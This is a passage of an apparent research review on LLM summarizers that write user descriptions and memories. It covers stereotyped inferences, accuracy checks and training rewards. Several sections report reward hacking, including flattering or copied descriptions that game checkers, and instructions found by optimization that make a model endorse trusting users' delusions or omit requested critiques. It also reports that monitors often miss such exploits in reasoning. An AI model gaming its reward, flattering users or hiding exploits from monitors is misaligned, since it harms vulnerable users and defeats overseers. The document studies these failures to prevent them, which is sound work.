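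An audit's result also depends on which cue signals a person's demographic group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares names, explicit statements and conversation histories. It reports that each produces different disparities between groups and that explicit statements generally have the strongest effect. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), African American Vernacular English shifted models' guesses about race more than any other implicit cue did. An audit that varies only names could therefore miss a summarizer that stereotypes people by dialect.

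### Guesses from real conversations

The effects look much smaller in single conversations with real people. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, could infer seven traits of PRISM participants from one conversation each. For gender and English proficiency, the model did better than always naming the most common group, but not for the other five traits. It guessed too often that users were male, aged 18 to 34 and native English speakers.

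The researchers then added questions about salary, benefits, law, politics and health to real conversations and compared three smaller models' answers across groups. Where the salary that a model recommended requesting differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

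The topic of the conversation explained more of the difference in recommended salaries than the user's group did. Models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about budgets or looking for work. Young people talk about job searches more often, which helps to explain why their recommended salaries were slightly lower. A model can thus treat groups differently without guessing who belongs to which. If Dana once asked for cheap recipes and the model then suggested she ask a hospital for a lower salary, it would again be giving a true detail too much weight.

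Longer histories reveal more about users. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their true age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people stated such facts and asked Llama 3.3 to infer them from the rest. The model's F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always naming the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, respectively.

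The errors fell mostly on people who did not fit the model's expectations:

| Users | Share identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Men | 89% |
| Women | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 69% |
| Aged 45 or over | 0% |
| Living in India | 95% |
| Living in Pakistan | 53% |

Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's written explanations and found recurring assumptions. The model took technical topics to mean that a user was male, technical skill to mean Western, fluent English to mean American, and modern interests to mean young. The researchers knew the users' true attributes, so they could tell that these guesses were wrong.

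The model correctly identified the gender of roughly 76% of users, while calling everyone a man would have been right for 66%. The model also did better for women, since that rule would have been wrong about all of them. But a summarizer could have avoided every error by leaving gender out.

### Claims in answers and stored memories

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, distinguished more carefully than the other audits between whether the given facts supported a claim and whether the claim was accurate. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. An LLM judge labelled each claim about the user using only the three facts, and separately checked it against the user's full profile. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 90% of 400 labels.

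| Type of claim | Average share |
|---|---|
| Restates the facts | 25.9% |
| Reasonable one-step inference | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | 10.5% |
| Invention with no basis | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues add the last two rows to get an "over-inference" rate of 41.6%. This rate includes lucky guesses, because it counts unsupported claims even when they match the profile. It also varies widely by task, from 27% for the gift to 58% for the home, where the user invites guesses by asking the model to imagine their flat. When the researchers instead asked models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. A summarizer's instructions may therefore matter as much as the stereotypes it has learned.

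The memories that ChatGPT stored were better supported. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories donated by ChatGPT users, 96% of which the system had saved without an explicit request. An LLM judge rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which the judge rated as weakly supported.

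Dash and colleagues emphasize a higher figure, 84%, for memories grounded directly in users' words. But this figure measures how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the user's record, and a long record contains most common words. The record also included earlier memories, so a bad memory could appear to support a later one. However, some of the memories judged unsupported may have come from uploaded files that the judge didn't see.

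The judge checked whether the descriptions were supported, not whether they were true, and nobody asked the users to confirm claims such as that they liked Nirvana. Arora and colleagues did ask people about their own summaries, but they asked only 20 LinkedIn employees. Audits of visible memories can also miss some of what a system stores. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five assistants with invented users and found that the visible memories revealed about 20% fewer personal attributes than the assistants had stored.

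### When the user contradicts the guess

A stereotype does less damage if the user can correct it. In the 2025 experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, some users stated their identity at the start and then discussed interests typical of a different group. Stating an identity usually reduced the stereotype's influence but did not always remove it. For example, when users who said they were white discussed interests typical of another race, the probe on Gemma favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one. Llama was less affected, though the probe still identified the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

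The researchers could reverse most of this by adjusting the model's internal activity towards the identity the user had stated. When the user had not stated an identity, adjusting the activity towards "no information" made the answers mention the stereotyped group even more often.

These users gave the correct information first, so the experiment doesn't show whether a later statement would remove a guess already in a description. Sun and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with two invented users. The models updated a stored profile over eight rounds, with instructions to remove an entry only if a new message directly contradicted it. No model removed an inference for that reason. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. Two users are too few to estimate a rate, but such a guess, once stored, could affect the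 answers Dana gets for months.

The largest test of contrary evidence, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), used preferences instead of identities. It simulated 1,000 users who reveal their preferences indirectly in long histories, for example through an email they want to improve. OpenAI's models had to give or choose the answer that suited each user. They succeeded 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against a stereotype. The history contained the relevant evidence in all three cases, so the models seem to have relied partly on what is typical.

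The models' accuracy also fell to 17.5% when a preference in the history belonged to someone other than the user. A model could make this mistake with Dana, who cooks for a brother with coeliac disease, by attributing his dietary needs to Dana.

### The case for using group averages

Some of this guessing helps users. If Dana has sent only one message, what is typical of nurses may be a better guide to her than what is typical of people in general, and asking her many questions first would be tiresome. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* cites earlier evidence that answers are more helpful when tailored to demographic subgroups.

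Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured both the benefit and a possible drawback. Seven models predicted how 1,000 real people had answered 55 questions in the World Values Survey. The models received either no information about the person, a short demographic profile, or a simulated conversation based on that profile. The table shows three of the seven models. Correlation measures how well the predictions matched each person's own answers, and the last two columns show how often the predictions were closer to the middle of the person's group than the person's own answers were.

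| | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Correlation, conversation | Closer to group, profile | Closer to group, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

Profiles improved the correlation for five of the seven models. Zhong and colleagues argue that the models achieved this by replacing individuals with a group prototype. They recommend that assistants rely on a person's conversations rather than demographic labels, because conversations reduced the pull towards the group in all seven models.

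The data support only part of this argument. Predictions made with incomplete information should stay near the average. If all you know about a woman is her nationality, the best guess at her height is the average for women of that nationality, even though nearly all of them are taller or shorter than that. A pull towards the group can therefore reflect sensible caution. When GPT-5.1 read conversations instead of a profile, its predictions moved away from the group but also matched people's own answers less well.

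The stronger objection to group averages is that the errors keep falling on the same people. A rule that is right for 70% of nurses is always wrong for the other 30%, and a stored description repeats the error in each new conversation. The people whom Llama 3.3 misread and the simulated users with unusual preferences would gain little from a higher average. Reducing stereotypes may also reduce the personalization that users want. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that process speech, the models that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalize less when users asked for it.

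Both sides can be right at different times. Group averages are easiest to defend for the first few questions, when the system knows almost nothing else about the user, and hardest when they are stated as facts in a lasting description, because the models in the pilot rarely withdrew a guess.

### What a downstream reward would add

No published study appears to have measured stereotyping in a summarizer's descriptions before and after training on a downstream reward. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* comes closest, with two hand-picked examples. The descriptions in these examples became less speculative, though one still contained a stray reference to baseball halfway through training.

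Jiang and colleagues came close to running the right experiment. They trained a small model to condense each history into a memory of about 2,000 tokens, and rewarded it when it answered correctly from that memory. It reached 55% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 46% for GPT-5-Chat given the full histories. But they broke down accuracy by stereotype only for OpenAI's models, not for the one they had trained, which could have become less accurate on unusual preferences even as its average rose. If accuracy rose by 10 points for typical and neutral preferences and fell by 5 for unusual ones, the average over equal numbers of each would still rise by 5.

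In theory, training should affect invented details and stereotypes differently. An invented detail, such as warm lighting in Dana's flat, does not help predict her choices, so a length penalty encourages the summarizer to drop it. A stereotype that fits most users does help, and under a right-or-wrong reward it can even score higher than weak personal evidence. Training could therefore make descriptions better supported overall while stereotypes account for a larger share of the remaining errors. LinkedIn's tendency to fill in sparse profiles fits this prediction, though nobody measured whether training strengthened it.

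The training data should also matter. Jiang and colleagues deliberately gave some of their simulated users preferences that go against stereotypes, so guessing from a user's group fails more often in their data than it would in a population where most people fit the stereotype. Data from real clicks or purchases would include unusual users only as often as they occur, so training a summarizer on it would reward recognizing them less.

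An approval reward has a similar bias towards the majority. Suppose a model assumes that nurses are cautious with money, and this raises approval by 5 points among the 70% who are and lowers it by 5 among the rest. Average approval rises by 2 points, so training favours the assumption. If Dana is in the minority, her thumbs-down counts against the assumption, but the group whose approval rises is more than twice as large.

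## Training constraints that could keep descriptions accurate

Developers can change the training in at least seven ways so that a false description gets a lower reward than a true one. Most of the evidence comes from models that summarize news or answer questions, because few of the summarizers described so far were trained with any check on accuracy.

### Staying close to the starting model

RLPF and several other systems include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, but gains in approval can easily outweigh it. Suppose the starting summarizer calls Dana "a sophisticated thinker about money" one time in ten, and training makes it do so every time. The KL term is then ln 10, or about 2.3. With the weight LinkedIn used, 0.001, the penalty is only 0.0023, while average approval rises by 0.108.

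A weight of about 0.15 would let the flattery rise only to 20%. But it would equally hold back a true sentence that raised approval by 0.12.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty with a reward that does concern accuracy. They trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, and rewarded each answer by the share of its sentences that a checking model classified as supported by the passages. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The exact-match score measures how often the model's answers contain the known correct answers.

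| | Supported sentences | Copied text | Length | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87% | 39% | 74 words | 6% | 45.5 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 99% | 73% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 92% | 39% | 60 words | 15% | 41.8 |

Copied sentences nearly always pass the check, so without the KL penalty the model learned to write almost nothing else. With the penalty, it copied at its original rate, but it refused more than twice as often, and more of its sentences were too empty to be wrong. A summarizer under the same pressure could keep its usual style and fall back on lines such as "Dana uses the assistant for many topics."

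### Rewarding prediction of recorded behaviour

A summarizer gains nothing by pleasing Dana if its reward depends only on choices she made before it wrote anything. BUMP, the method that Ju and colleagues published in June 2026, needs only a record of what people did, with no ratings and no labelled tasks. Its reward combines the two matching tests described earlier:

reward = 1/log₂(a + 1) + 1/log₂(b + 1) − length penalty,

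where a is the place that the frozen judge gives Dana's own activity among nine items, and b is the place it gives her description among nine. First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. The judge repeats each ranking with the list in a different random order, because such judges tend to favour whatever comes early.

BUMP's descriptions were about as useful as ones trained for a specific task. In a tagging test, a model with no information about the user was right 56.5% of the time. Accuracy was 71.3% with an untrained description, 88.9% with one trained on that task, and 89.4% with BUMP's. Ju and colleagues write that their reward makes the profile a faithful description of the user, but their main experiments measure only how well the profile supports other tasks. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025), which trains profiles to help answer questions about a user, has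 human raters grade how accurately each profile summarizes the history, separately from how well it helps them predict the user's preferences.

A variant called BUMP+ may weaken the incentive to stereotype. It takes four of the eight competing descriptions from the users most similar to the one being described. "Dana is a nurse" could be enough to single her out among eight strangers, but if several of them are also nurses, the description has to include something more particular to her. Ju and colleagues did not measure stereotyping, and the variant changed the other results only slightly.

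As with other prediction rewards, false statements that predict well, such as "Dana has coeliac disease", still earn the full reward.

### Checking claims against the history

Developers can also reward accuracy directly. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first should also accept the second. A classifier trained to recognize entailment can check whether a source supports a summary.

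Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used such a classifier to train a summarizer of BBC news articles. For each summary,

reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × log(p_start / p_trained).

P(entailed) is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the probabilities that the starting and trained summarizers give to the text. Three people then judged each of 100 summaries from every version, with instructions to reject any that deviated even slightly from the article.

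| | Classifier accepts | People find it supported | People find it relevant | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64% | 27% | 62% | 21.7 words |
| Stronger KL penalty (α = 0.2) | 83% | 39% | 71% | 20.1 words |
| Weaker KL penalty (α = 0.1) | 95% | 57% | 78% | 17.7 words |

Training with the weaker penalty doubled the share of summaries that people found supported. The stronger penalty limited the improvement, probably because it kept the model close to the starting summarizer, which was itself unfaithful. The two versions also sampled their words differently, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

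People still rejected 43% of the summaries from the model trained with the weaker penalty, but the classifier rejected only 5%. More training against the same classifier could hardly have removed the remaining errors, because the classifier already accepted nearly all of the summaries.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, train models to turn a record of a user's searches and clicks into several "personas", each with a label, some descriptions and a list of supporting activities. An LLM judge scores whether the listed activities directly support the label and each description. The reward combines this score with others, such as how well the activities belong together. The trained models outscored much larger ones, including GPT-5.1, on the average of three quality measures. Their personas also predicted later activity better,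 so checking claims need not make descriptions less useful.

An LLM judge can also cite evidence that doesn't exist. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) describes an audit of 1,288 claims in 50 user profiles that guarded against this by requiring the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to cite a post as evidence for each claim it accepted. A plain text search confirmed 93.4% of the citations. The search shows that the cited words exist, but a person or another model still has to decide whether they support the claim.

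### How summarizers can pass the check

Copying text is the easiest way for a model to pass an accuracy check. Pham and colleagues penalized copied text, which reduced copying to 12%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar problem with models' written reasoning. When each faithful sentence earned 1 and each unfaithful one −1, the model learned to write correct sentences that added no information.

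Pham and colleagues give credit only to sentences that the passages support, that the model has not copied, and that the question alone does not support. Training also compares each sentence with other sentences, so an empty sentence cannot earn credit just because the rest of the answer is good. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, while the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. People who checked answers from one model found that 33.2% of its sentences were unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

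This method rewards writing supported sentences but never rewards declining to write, which is a drawback for user descriptions. The trained models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer. When a user's history is nearly empty, as with the school employee on LinkedIn, the model should write less.

A checker for user descriptions should also treat a lack of support as seriously as a contradiction, because the evidence mostly neither supports nor contradicts flattery and stereotypes. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) scores a claim 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1.5 if the evidence contradicts it, then averages the scores to get the reward. If Dana's history neither supports nor contradicts "Dana is a gifted writer", adding that claim to four supported ones would lower the average from 1 to 0.8, while adding a contradicted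 claim would lower it to 0.5 (assuming that the checker is certain each time).

If Dana said she was training for a marathon but has since stopped without mentioning it, even a perfect check against the history would pass the claim that she is training for one. Adding a date helps, because "In March, Dana said she was training for a marathon" stays true.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the earlier example about investing, the accurate description received an approval score of 0.60, and the flattering one, which contains one unsupported claim, received 0.72. If a checker flags every unsupported claim and nothing else, the penalty for each flagged claim must exceed 0.12, or training will still favour the flattering description.

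Real checkers miss some claims and wrongly flag others. If the checker catches half of the flattering claims, the average cost of flattery is only half the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 0.24. If it also flags 10% of accurate descriptions by mistake, they lose reward too, and the condition becomes

0.60 − 0.1 × penalty > 0.72 − 0.5 × penalty,

so the penalty must exceed 0.30. In general, it must exceed the gain from flattery divided by the difference between the two flagging rates.

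| Flattery caught | Accurate descriptions flagged | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 10% | no penalty is enough |

At a penalty of exactly 0.30, the two descriptions receive the same reward in the third row, so training would not change the starting rate of flattery. At a penalty of 0.60, the accurate description's reward would be 0.12 higher. With a KL weight of 0.05, flattery would then fall from 10% of descriptions to about 1%.

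The catch rate will probably fall below 50%, because training reinforces whatever flattery the checker misses. If the summarizer switches from "gifted writer" to "promising writer" and the checker catches only 20% of such claims, a penalty of 0.60 is no longer enough unless the weaker compliment also gets much less approval.

A large penalty can also lead the summarizer to leave out true facts. Suppose the checker wrongly flags one true claim in 50. With a penalty of 0.60, each true claim then lowers the reward by an average of 0.012, so the summarizer scores better by leaving out any fact that raises approval by less than that. For example, mentioning that Dana took the first investment suggestion without asking anything further may not raise her approval at all, in which case the summarizer would score better by omitting it.

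### True claims that still mislead

A summarizer can flatter Dana without writing anything false. The description "Dana works nights as a nurse, is training for a marathon and has written two short stories" is admiring, and her history supports every claim in it. But it leaves out the plot hole and her low rating of the reply that mentioned it. Checking each claim separately cannot detect this slant, because it comes from which facts the summarizer included and which it left out.

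A generator can also manipulate users with true claims, as in the earlier example of Dana's trust in financial advice. A claim checker would pass the claim about her trust whether the generator used it to explain risks or to sell her something.

Detecting manipulation requires checking how the generator uses the claim. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, developed a method for a related problem. They gave a model math problems with some solutions in the prompt, told it not to use the solutions, and used a reward model that saw only the text to choose the best of 16 answers. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of answers that disclosed use of the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. To test whether the model had relied on a solution, they replaced it with an unrelated one and checked whether the answer changed. Giving the reward model this kind of evidence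 made misleading explanations less common.

Developers could test descriptions in the same way, by generating answers with and without the sentence about Dana's trust in financial advice. The sentence protects her if including it makes the answer explain the risks more fully, but helps to exploit her if including it makes the answer drop the warnings. Someone would still have to judge which change had occurred, and the test requires generating an extra answer for each sentence and question.

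### Measuring what the description leaves out

Training that checks a description's claims also has to measure coverage, the share of important facts from the user's history that the description includes. Otherwise a summarizer can avoid every penalty by writing almost nothing, or by writing only the pleasant facts.

A profile can omit relevant evidence even when nearly all its claims are supported. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) shortened user profiles to suit particular tasks, keeping about 23% of the text. The original profiles supported 97.5% of the claims in the shortened ones, but the shortened profiles kept only 83.3% of the known evidence about the user's preferences. The researchers checked claims against the original profile rather than the user's history, so they would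 have missed any mistake carried over from that profile.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a model one reward for including facts from a checklist and another for stating them correctly. For Dana, the checklist would need to include the plot hole and the unquestioned investment advice. Counting how often each topic appears would not produce this checklist, because she asked for gluten-free recipes nine times and about investing only once.

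Choi and colleagues measure coverage as the share of a user's recorded activities that at least one persona lists as evidence. Any share of 70% or more earns full marks. This leaves room for brief summaries, but it also lets the model leave out up to 30% of the record without losing marks, and the omitted part could include everything unflattering. A persona can also list an activity as evidence without mentioning it in the text.

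### Matching a known profile

Simulated users offer a more direct test, because the developers know the truth about them. RLPA, the system by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, rewards both the profile that the model writes at each turn and the reply that follows. The profile has ten fields, including marital status and personality traits, and the first reward compares it with the true profile:

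profile reward = 2 × matching items / (items written + items in the true profile).

The first reward is the F1 score, which falls when the model writes wrong items or omits true ones. The second reward is 1 if GPT-4o-mini judges that the user would want to continue talking, and 0 otherwise. In a check of 300 replies, these judgments matched those of human annotators 87% of the time.

GPT-4o scored how well the replies of several systems suited the users, both with profiles in the format used for training and with profiles in a new format:

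| | Familiar format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Same model, trained on example replies | 44.3 | 24.4 |
| Same model, trained on preferred and rejected replies | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Same model, trained with RLPA | 73.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to criticize and revise its replies | 74.6 | 54.7 |

A small model trained with RLPA nearly matched GPT-4o. In a longer test, its profile accuracy score rose from 9 out of 100 after the first turn to 53 after 50 turns, close to the maximum possible given what the users had revealed.

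The profile reward encourages guessing, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues do not discuss. Adding an item raises the average reward whenever the item's chance of being right is more than half the current reward. Suppose Dana's true profile has 12 items and the model has written four, three of them correctly. The reward is 6/16, or 0.375, so any further guess with more than a 19% chance of being right raises the average. "Married" would meet that threshold, and so would most stereotypes about nurses. When the model has no information about the user, almost any guess raises the average. Under a rule that added 1 for each correct item and subtracted 4 for each wrong one, only guesses with more than an 80% chance of being right would do so.

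Zhao and colleagues made this worse when they built the true profiles. Where the original data lacked a detail, they had GPT-4o-mini "freely supplement it based on reasonable assumptions". The simulated users therefore fit a language model's assumptions about what is typical more closely than real people do, so a summarizer that guesses the typical answer will be right more often than it would be with real people.

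Matching items is also error-prone, since different phrases can mean the same thing. When Zhao and colleagues asked six models to count the matching items in pairs of profiles, the best model was exactly right 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 35%. The larger limitation is that there is no complete, true profile for real users. A summarizer trained on simulated people could still write false descriptions of real ones.

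### Critique and editing during training

A single score doesn't identify what was wrong with a model's text. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds written criticism. The experiment trains a model to answer users based on a profile it is given, not to write the profile.

They began with an ordinary reward model, trained on pairs of answers to score the better one higher. A model trained against it wrote long answers and stressed how personalized they were. Asked for a restaurant near a robotics exhibition, it addressed the user by name, mentioned the user's Tesla and compared the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors. It ended with a note that the answer "fully takes into account" the user's background and preferences. The note raised the reward without improving the recommendation,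 much like the verdicts in LinkedIn's summaries.

Zhu and colleagues replaced this reward model with one that first writes a critique and then scores helpfulness, personalization and naturalness. The answering model revises its answer in response to the critique, and training uses both the original and the revised answers. The table shows how often the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model beat those of GPT-4o, after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

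| Training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 51.8% | 995 tokens |
| Reward model that writes critiques, no editing | 59.5% | 409 tokens |
| Critiques and editing | 64.1% | 447 tokens |

In the main comparison, the full method raised the win rate from 53.1% to 64.1% for this model and from 65.2% to 76.8% for one twice the size. (One table gives 61.6% as the larger model's starting figure, but its own results by difficulty average 65.2%.)

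Before training, the ordinary reward model had looked almost as good as the critique-writing model of the same size. It chose the better of two personalized answers 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the critique-writing model. A developer would not have expected from these figures alone that the ordinary model would fail so much worse in training. Test results for a claim checker could be just as misleading if developers tested it only on descriptions from an untrained summarizer.

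If the method were applied to descriptions, the critic would read Dana's history and object that nothing in it shows she is gifted. The summarizer could then change the line to "writes short stories", and training would make the corrected version more probable. A correction is more informative than a penalty, but the method depends on the critic noticing the problem, and a summarizer could learn to use compliments too mild to attract criticism.

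Zhu and colleagues' critic checks how well an answer uses the profile but doesn't check whether the profile is true. Its feedback also recommends removing explicit personal references and working the user's preferences in naturally. This improves the writing, but Dana would be less likely to notice if her profile wrongly listed coeliac disease.

### Judges and generators held out of training

A summarizer can exploit the quirks of whichever model computes its reward. Developers can score the finished descriptions with models that weren't used in training, or rotate several models during training so that exploiting one model's quirks doesn't always earn a higher reward. Choi and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as the judge in training and GPT-5.1 on the test data.

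Pham and colleagues' results show that an outside checker can miss copying if it tests for the same thing as the checker used in training. Two checkers that had played no part in training also rated copied sentences as better supported than original ones. So did people, who rejected 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others in one dataset. The higher ratings were justified, since a copied sentence does match its source.

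Giving credit for original sentences worked better. Pham and colleagues asked two outside models which of two whole answers would serve a reader better. Training with the faithfulness reward and a KL penalty raised the average reward from 83.5 to 92.7, but the trained models' answers won only about 44% of comparisons with the untrained models' answers. With credit for original sentences, the average reward rose less, to 90.6, and the trained models' answers won about 50% of comparisons.

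A held-out judge could read the user's history and identify what an honest acquaintance would add to the description. A held-out generator is less useful for testing accuracy because false descriptions, like true ones, can transfer between generators. Developers who repeatedly choose the version that a held-out judge rates highest start to optimize for that judge, so they need to keep at least one judge unused until the end.

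### A floor on accuracy

Constrained optimization replaces a fixed penalty with a requirement. For example, the developer might train the model to maximize approval while keeping at least 95% of its descriptions accurate. A common method adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when accuracy is below that level and lowering it when accuracy is above, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether a penalty of 0.12 or 0.30 is enough.

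None of the summarizers described so far was trained this way. Choi and colleagues' 70% coverage threshold comes closest, but it is only one part of a weighted sum, so high scores on the other parts can make up for missing it. Han and colleagues' untested proposal to reward Love reactions only when an answer is also helpful is similar.

If flattery earns more approval than accuracy, a summarizer that must be accurate in at least 95% of cases gets the most reward by flattering users in the other 5%. If it flattered users in only 2% of cases before training, training would make its descriptions less accurate even though it met the requirement throughout.

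The floor also applies to the share of descriptions the checker passes, which can differ from the share that are accurate. Suppose the checker catches half of flattering descriptions and wrongly flags 10% of accurate ones. If 5% of descriptions are flattering, it flags 12% of all descriptions, so a developer might set the limit there. If the summarizer then learns to write compliments that the checker catches only 20% of the time, flattery can reach 20% of descriptions before the checker flags more than 12%. A limit below 10% would be worse, because even an honest summarizer could meet it only by writing descriptions that are unusually easy to verify, such as copied or empty ones.

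An average can also hide errors concentrated in a small group of users. Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit users who made up only 2% of the total, and a 95% accuracy floor could be met even if every description of those users were false. Separate floors for different groups would help, but the developer would have to know which users reward flattery. Human reviewers could check a random sample of descriptions from each group against the full histories, which would also show whether the automatic checker had become less reliable during training.

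## Whether people can catch a bad description by reading it

Users can read and correct a text description, but not an embedding. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) made this a central argument for replacing numerical profiles with text, and Nam and colleagues also present PLUS's summaries as transparent to users. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) repeats the argument and gives the example of a user who deletes a wrongly inferred dislike. If the argument holds, developers can rely on users to correct some of the errors that training introduces.

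An auditor wants to know what training has taught the summarizer, while a user like Dana wants to know whether her description is right. The evidence is more encouraging for auditors, but it comes mainly from a language model checking written instructions, not from people reading descriptions of users.

### Reading the instructions that optimization produces

Biddulph and Carroll tested whether a language model acting as a monitor detects an exploit more easily in a written prompt than in the reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning. They used GEPA, a method that improves a model's standing instructions and leaves its weights alone:

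1. A model called the executor answers ten training questions under the current instructions, and a scoring rule rewards each answer.
2. A stronger model, the optimizer, reads the instructions, questions, answers and rewards, and writes new instructions.
3. If the new instructions earn a higher average reward on the same questions, GEPA tests them on 50 others and adds them to a pool.
4. GEPA picks instructions from the pool, favouring those that do best on at least some questions, and starts again.

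One setting was the delusion test described earlier, in which the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI. Under the highest-scoring instructions, answers to people who follow AI plans without checking them had to open with a phrase such as "Absolutely" and never express doubt, while answers to people who consult experts had to reject the idea kindly but firmly. Anyone who read these instructions could see why the executor, when given them, endorsed the delusions of trusting users 92% of the time.

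Biddulph and Carroll then took answers in which a model had used the exploit and asked GPT-5 whether the exploit was stated in GEPA's instructions or, for models trained by reinforcement learning, in the reasoning they wrote before answering. Among trained models that exploited trusting users at least 80% of the time, GPT-5 found the exploit stated in the reasoning in about 45% of cases. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, the figure would have been about 75%, still clearly below the figure for GEPA's instructions. Both figures count any plan to agree for reasons other than truth. The specific rule of agreeing with trusting users rarely appeared in the reasoning.

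The gap was wider in a word puzzle where users asked the model to list the weaknesses of its own solution. The grader read this list, so the model could raise its reward by leaving it out. Of the instructions that often led to hacking, 93% stated this trick, compared with 1% of the trained models' reasoning.

These instructions came from runs in which the researchers had asked the optimizer to look for exploits. Without that request, only one run in each of these two settings led to frequent hacking, and the instructions from the word puzzle run stated the trick in 32% of cases. GEPA therefore works well for making an exploit readable but is less reliable at finding one.

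An editor can delete an exploit once it is in writing. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro remove the passages that led to hacking. From one set of instructions for the delusional users, it removed everything about trust and kept only the advice on rejecting false ideas kindly. Across the settings, these deletions lowered the proxy reward and raised the true reward. In the word puzzle, the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49, and hacking fell from 47% of answers to 25%.

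In the word puzzle, the editor, Gemini, needed to know what kind of hacking to look for. With only a general definition of hacking, the true reward reached just 0.41 and hacking stayed at 43%. Gemini left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", which seem harmless to a reader who doesn't know that users had asked for criticism. In the delusion setting, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

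### Why a description gives less away

GEPA's instructions contained a complete rule, which was to agree with the user if the user trusts AI. A description contains only the condition, that the user trusts AI. In the delusion setting, this information was in the summaries of past conversations. According to one summary, the user "would follow every step exactly as given without consulting other sources". This was true, and a user who read it would have no reason to object.

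Dash and colleagues print a similar remark that ChatGPT stored about a real person. It describes a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. A reader can't tell from this memory whether a generator would use it to take more care or to get away with taking less.

GEPA stores what training teaches in text that people can read, while reinforcement learning stores it in the summarizer's weights, and the description is only an output of those weights. Developers could use GEPA on the summarizer's own instructions, where an exploit might appear as "always mention whether the user checks advice". Biddulph and Carroll did not try this. In two of their three settings, GEPA's instructions earned less reward than reinforcement learning did, so some exploits might never appear in the instructions.

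When one set of instructions serves every user, one person can read it in full, but a summarizer writes a different text for each user, so its tendencies show up only when someone compares many descriptions. Suppose it mentioned users' trust in AI in 5% of descriptions before training and 10% afterwards. Dana could never notice the change because she sees only her own description, and an auditor would need about 220 descriptions from each version for the difference to reach two standard errors.

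Biddulph and Carroll also found a few instructions that caused hacking without calling for it. One instruction was to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the executor to support delusions with pseudoscience. They expect a careful reader to find such an instruction odd. In a user description, though, "is interested in quantum physics and surveillance technology" would look ordinary.

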